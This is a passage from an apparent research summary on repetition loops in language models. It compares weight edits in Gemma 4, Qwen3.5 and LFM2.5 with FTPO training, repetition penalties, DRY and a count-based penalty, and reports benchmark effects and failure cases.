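| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

In E2B, reversing a single neuron in layer 10 removed all 13 loops but lowered the score on one benchmark by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers therefore made the reversal slightly weaker and tripled the output of a neuron in layer 12. With these changes, the largest loss on any benchmark was 0.7 points.

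### Results on new prompts

The held-out test used six prompts and new random seeds. Across all four models, the edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. The improvement was clearest in E4B and 31B. The small change in 26B could be due to chance.

Four of the six prompts were rewordings of lists the researchers had used to choose the edits. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on them with or without the edits. The test therefore shows that the edits still work when the wording changes, but not whether they work on other lists that cause loops. When the researchers accounted for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction in loops was still statistically distinguishable from zero, but the reductions in individual models were not.

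The single-neuron edit did much worse here than in the first test. It reduced E2B's loops only from 6 to 4, because it removed five but caused three new ones. The two-neuron edit left one loop, but it made some answers less complete. With reasoning on, E2B finished 33 of 48 answers within the 1,536-token limit, down from 44 before the edit, and listed about 13 fewer distinct items on average.

On five general benchmarks, no selected edit lowered a score by more than 0.9 points. The researchers had used these benchmarks to help choose between candidate edits, so they also ran three others that they had not used. On these, the changes ranged from −3.4 to +4.0 points, and none was statistically detectable. But with only 500 questions per benchmark, a loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

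As a control, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits to each model, applying the same operation to the same number of components in the same layers as the selected edit. The selected edit left fewer loops than any of the five random ones in E4B, in E2B without reasoning and in 31B with reasoning. In 31B with reasoning, 27% of outputs looped before any edit, 17.5% looped on average after a random edit and 6% looped after the selected one.

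Disabling the three selected experts in 26B reduced looping about as much as disabling three random ones. With reasoning on, the share of looping outputs fell from 10% to 4% with the selected experts disabled, and to 5% on average with random ones disabled. Almost any small change to this model may stop some loops. The router's strong tendency to choose the three selected experts during a loop is therefore poor evidence that they cause it.

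### Why the edited neurons are not a loop circuit

If a model had one set of neurons for repetition, those neurons would rank highly in every loop. To test this, the researchers repeated the scoring on six loops from E4B and six from 31B. Between loops from the same prompt, the rankings had a mean correlation of 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B. On average, two lists of the 100 highest-ranked neurons shared about 10 neurons in E4B and 20 in 31B. The layer with the strongest effect on the loop token never matched the layer they had edited.

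The search in 31B gave a similar result. The researchers ranked neurons separately for loops about two television series, *The Wire* and *Firefly*. When they removed only neurons that ranked highly for both, at least 9 of the 13 loops that occurred with reasoning remained. Removing the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire*, 38 of which were on both lists, stopped all 13. Many of the neurons whose removal stopped loops may therefore support a particular wrong answer, such as the title "The Detail", rather than repetition in general.

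In E2B, the best component to edit to prevent a loop was different from the components that directly produced the repeated word. In one constellation loop, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Setting the feed-forward output of layer 13 to zero reduced this to 0.017, and removing the attention output of layer 14 or the feed-forward output of layer 15 reduced it further. But removing loop-promoting neurons from layer 15 led the model to repeat a different constellation. The layer 10 neuron that the researchers eventually reversed changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 at that position.

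They suggest that this neuron has a small effect on each token, which adds up over hundreds of tokens and steers the model towards repeating one answer. Other neurons can have the same effect, since removing the three strongest in layer 10 still left 4 of the 13 loops, on different constellations. Reversing the neuron would also counteract these others. To test whether the effect builds up before the loop, one could apply the reversal only until the list begins to collapse, and in a separate run only afterwards.

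### Longer answers

The edits looked less successful when the models were allowed to reason for longer. The researchers gave the two larger models three difficult list prompts with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table shows the results of 48 attempts by each version.

| Model | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
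| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Both edited models looped less but also finished fewer answers. Most of the difference came from the models correcting themselves until they reached the limit, with remarks such as "Let me start over". Lazaridis and colleagues point out that removing repetition cannot supply a fact the model lacks. This agrees with Ivgi and colleagues' view that models repeat themselves when they lack the knowledge to continue.

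Missing knowledge does not explain every failure. With the 4,000-token limit, the original 31B model listed all 88 constellations in five of eight attempts, while the edited model did so in one. The original ended its reasoning by going through the alphabet to check for missing names, writing "(none)" after letters without any. The edited model usually skipped this check and then failed to finish. The check is repetitive, so the edit may have suppressed useful repetition along with the harmful kind.

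The smaller models, E2B and E4B, finished at least 46 of 48 long answers with or without the edits.

### Tests on Qwen3.5 and LFM2.5

To test the approach outside Gemma, the researchers reversed 100 neurons in layer 12 of Qwen3.5 4B. On 400 new prompts, the edit removed 56 loops and introduced 24, reducing the total from 74 to 42. A second detector, which also recognises longer repeated passages, counted 181 loops before the edit and 104 after.

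They compared this with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a method from Liquid AI that trains a model to prefer other tokens where loops begin. With about 10,800 training examples and early stopping, neither detector found any loops in Qwen's outputs, but 113 of the 181 outputs that had looped before still ran to the token limit without finishing. Training for longer brought some loops back and reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88% to 15%. On Gemma 4 E4B, where the procedure yielded only about 2,000 examples, FTPO left the number of loops at 18 of 96, while setting three neurons to zero had reduced it to 2.

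The test on LFM2.5 1.2B was very small, with nine outputs. Setting 100 neurons to zero reduced loops from four to one, and one of five random edits did equally well.

### Repetition penalties

Programs can also discourage repetition without changing the model, by adjusting its output logits. For every token that has already appeared, the usual repetition penalty divides a positive logit by a constant r and multiplies a negative one by r, so r = 1 has no effect.

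The penalty applies whether or not a token should recur. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B 30 times for a long program in the language Rust. With r at 1.00 or 1.15, the code was sound. At 1.30, however, 22 of the 30 programs ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of these contained invented or invalid code. The model wrote the correct command "writeln!" early on but later wrote "writable!" instead, which does not exist.

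To see how this can happen, suppose that "writeln" has a logit of 20 and an unused wrong alternative has 17 (both numbers are invented). A penalty of 1.15 lowers the logit of "writeln" to 17.4, which is still the higher of the two, but a penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 15.4, below the alternative. A model with a wider margin between the right token and the alternatives would be safer, which may be why 31B wrote sound code at all three settings. The edited E4B needs no penalty to avoid most loops, and its Rust code was also sound.

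### DRY

A more selective method, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), penalises a token only if it would continue a passage that has occurred before. Its inventor is the first author of the main evaluation, by Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. For each candidate token, DRY finds the longest match between the end of the text and an earlier passage that the same token followed. If the match has n tokens, and n is at least L, DRY subtracts

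λ β^(n−L)

from the token's logit. The usual settings are λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. Suppose that a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "the cat sat on the" again. If each word is one token, the match is five tokens long and "mat" loses about 4.3 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 73. After a ten-token match the penalty would be about 70. The word "mat" in a new sentence would lose nothing.

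Tables, dialogue and lists have to repeat some symbols. DRY therefore never penalises tokens that contain a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and it does not extend a match back past one. In structured text, it penalised a necessary formatting token at 28.4% of steps without these "sequence breakers" and at 1.2% with them.

In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. DRY reduced this from 12.4% to 6.5% of steps, and an ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. Penalising random tokens equally often had almost no effect, so DRY works because it penalises the tokens that would extend a repeat. Forbidding every repeated four-token sequence reduced the rate to 4.3%, but it also lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.1% to 81.2%, compared with 92.0% under DRY.

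### The blind spot in DRY

The sequence breakers also limit DRY's ability to end a loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) starts from how top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens. With p = 0.9, a token with a probability of at least 0.9 is the only candidate left. If this is true of every token in a repeated passage, the program cannot leave the loop, however long it runs. A penalty helps only if it is large enough to make other tokens candidates again.

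If the longest stretch without a breaker in the repeated passage has g tokens, DRY can match at most g − 1 of them, so its penalty cannot exceed

λ β^(g−1−L)

With the usual settings, the penalty is limited to 4.3 for g = 6 and 13.1 for g = 8. At g = 6, a token with a raw probability above about 0.9985 remains the only candidate despite the penalty, and most of the models tested assign probabilities this high after many repeats. Chen and Wang confirmed this by inserting a colon after every g tokens in repeated sentences. Of the loops that had no exit under top-p sampling alone, 61% still had none with DRY at g = 6, compared with 0.2% at g = 8. When models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred under DRY had a g of 7 or less. Such loops are typical of dialogue, short lines and structured data.

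Their remedy is a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, including any breakers. The penalty triples with each further occurrence. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, adding it to DRY reduced loops from 167 to 34, and the number that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0.

Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered accuracy in mathematics, an effect Weidmann and colleagues had not found. The accuracy of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B fell by 2.5 to 5.1 points on GSM8K and by 11.4 to 14.2 points on a harder set of problems. Mathematical working often repeats expressions, and DRY penalises matches as short as two tokens. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Weidmann and colleagues had tested a much larger model on easier problems, with DRY searching a shorter stretch of text for repeats.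 Shortening that stretch for Qwen recovered only about a third of the accuracy it had lost on the harder problems.

DRY also interferes with requested copying. When the user asked the model to repeat a text several times, DRY cut the success rate from more than 90% to about 10%. Replacing DRY's length-based penalty with the count-based one restored normal accuracy in mathematics, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the limit. On a stricter set of copying tasks, the replacement reversed about half of the loss DRY had caused.

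Neither penalty is likely to prevent a list like E2B's. DRY can match only a few tokens at a time because line breaks and changing numbers separate the repetitions of "Volans", and the list never has the 24 identical tokens in a row that would trigger the count-based penalty. The weight edits can reduce this kind of repetition. On the *Firefly* prompt used for selection, E4B's lists collapsed in 11 of 16 attempts before the edit and in one afterwards.
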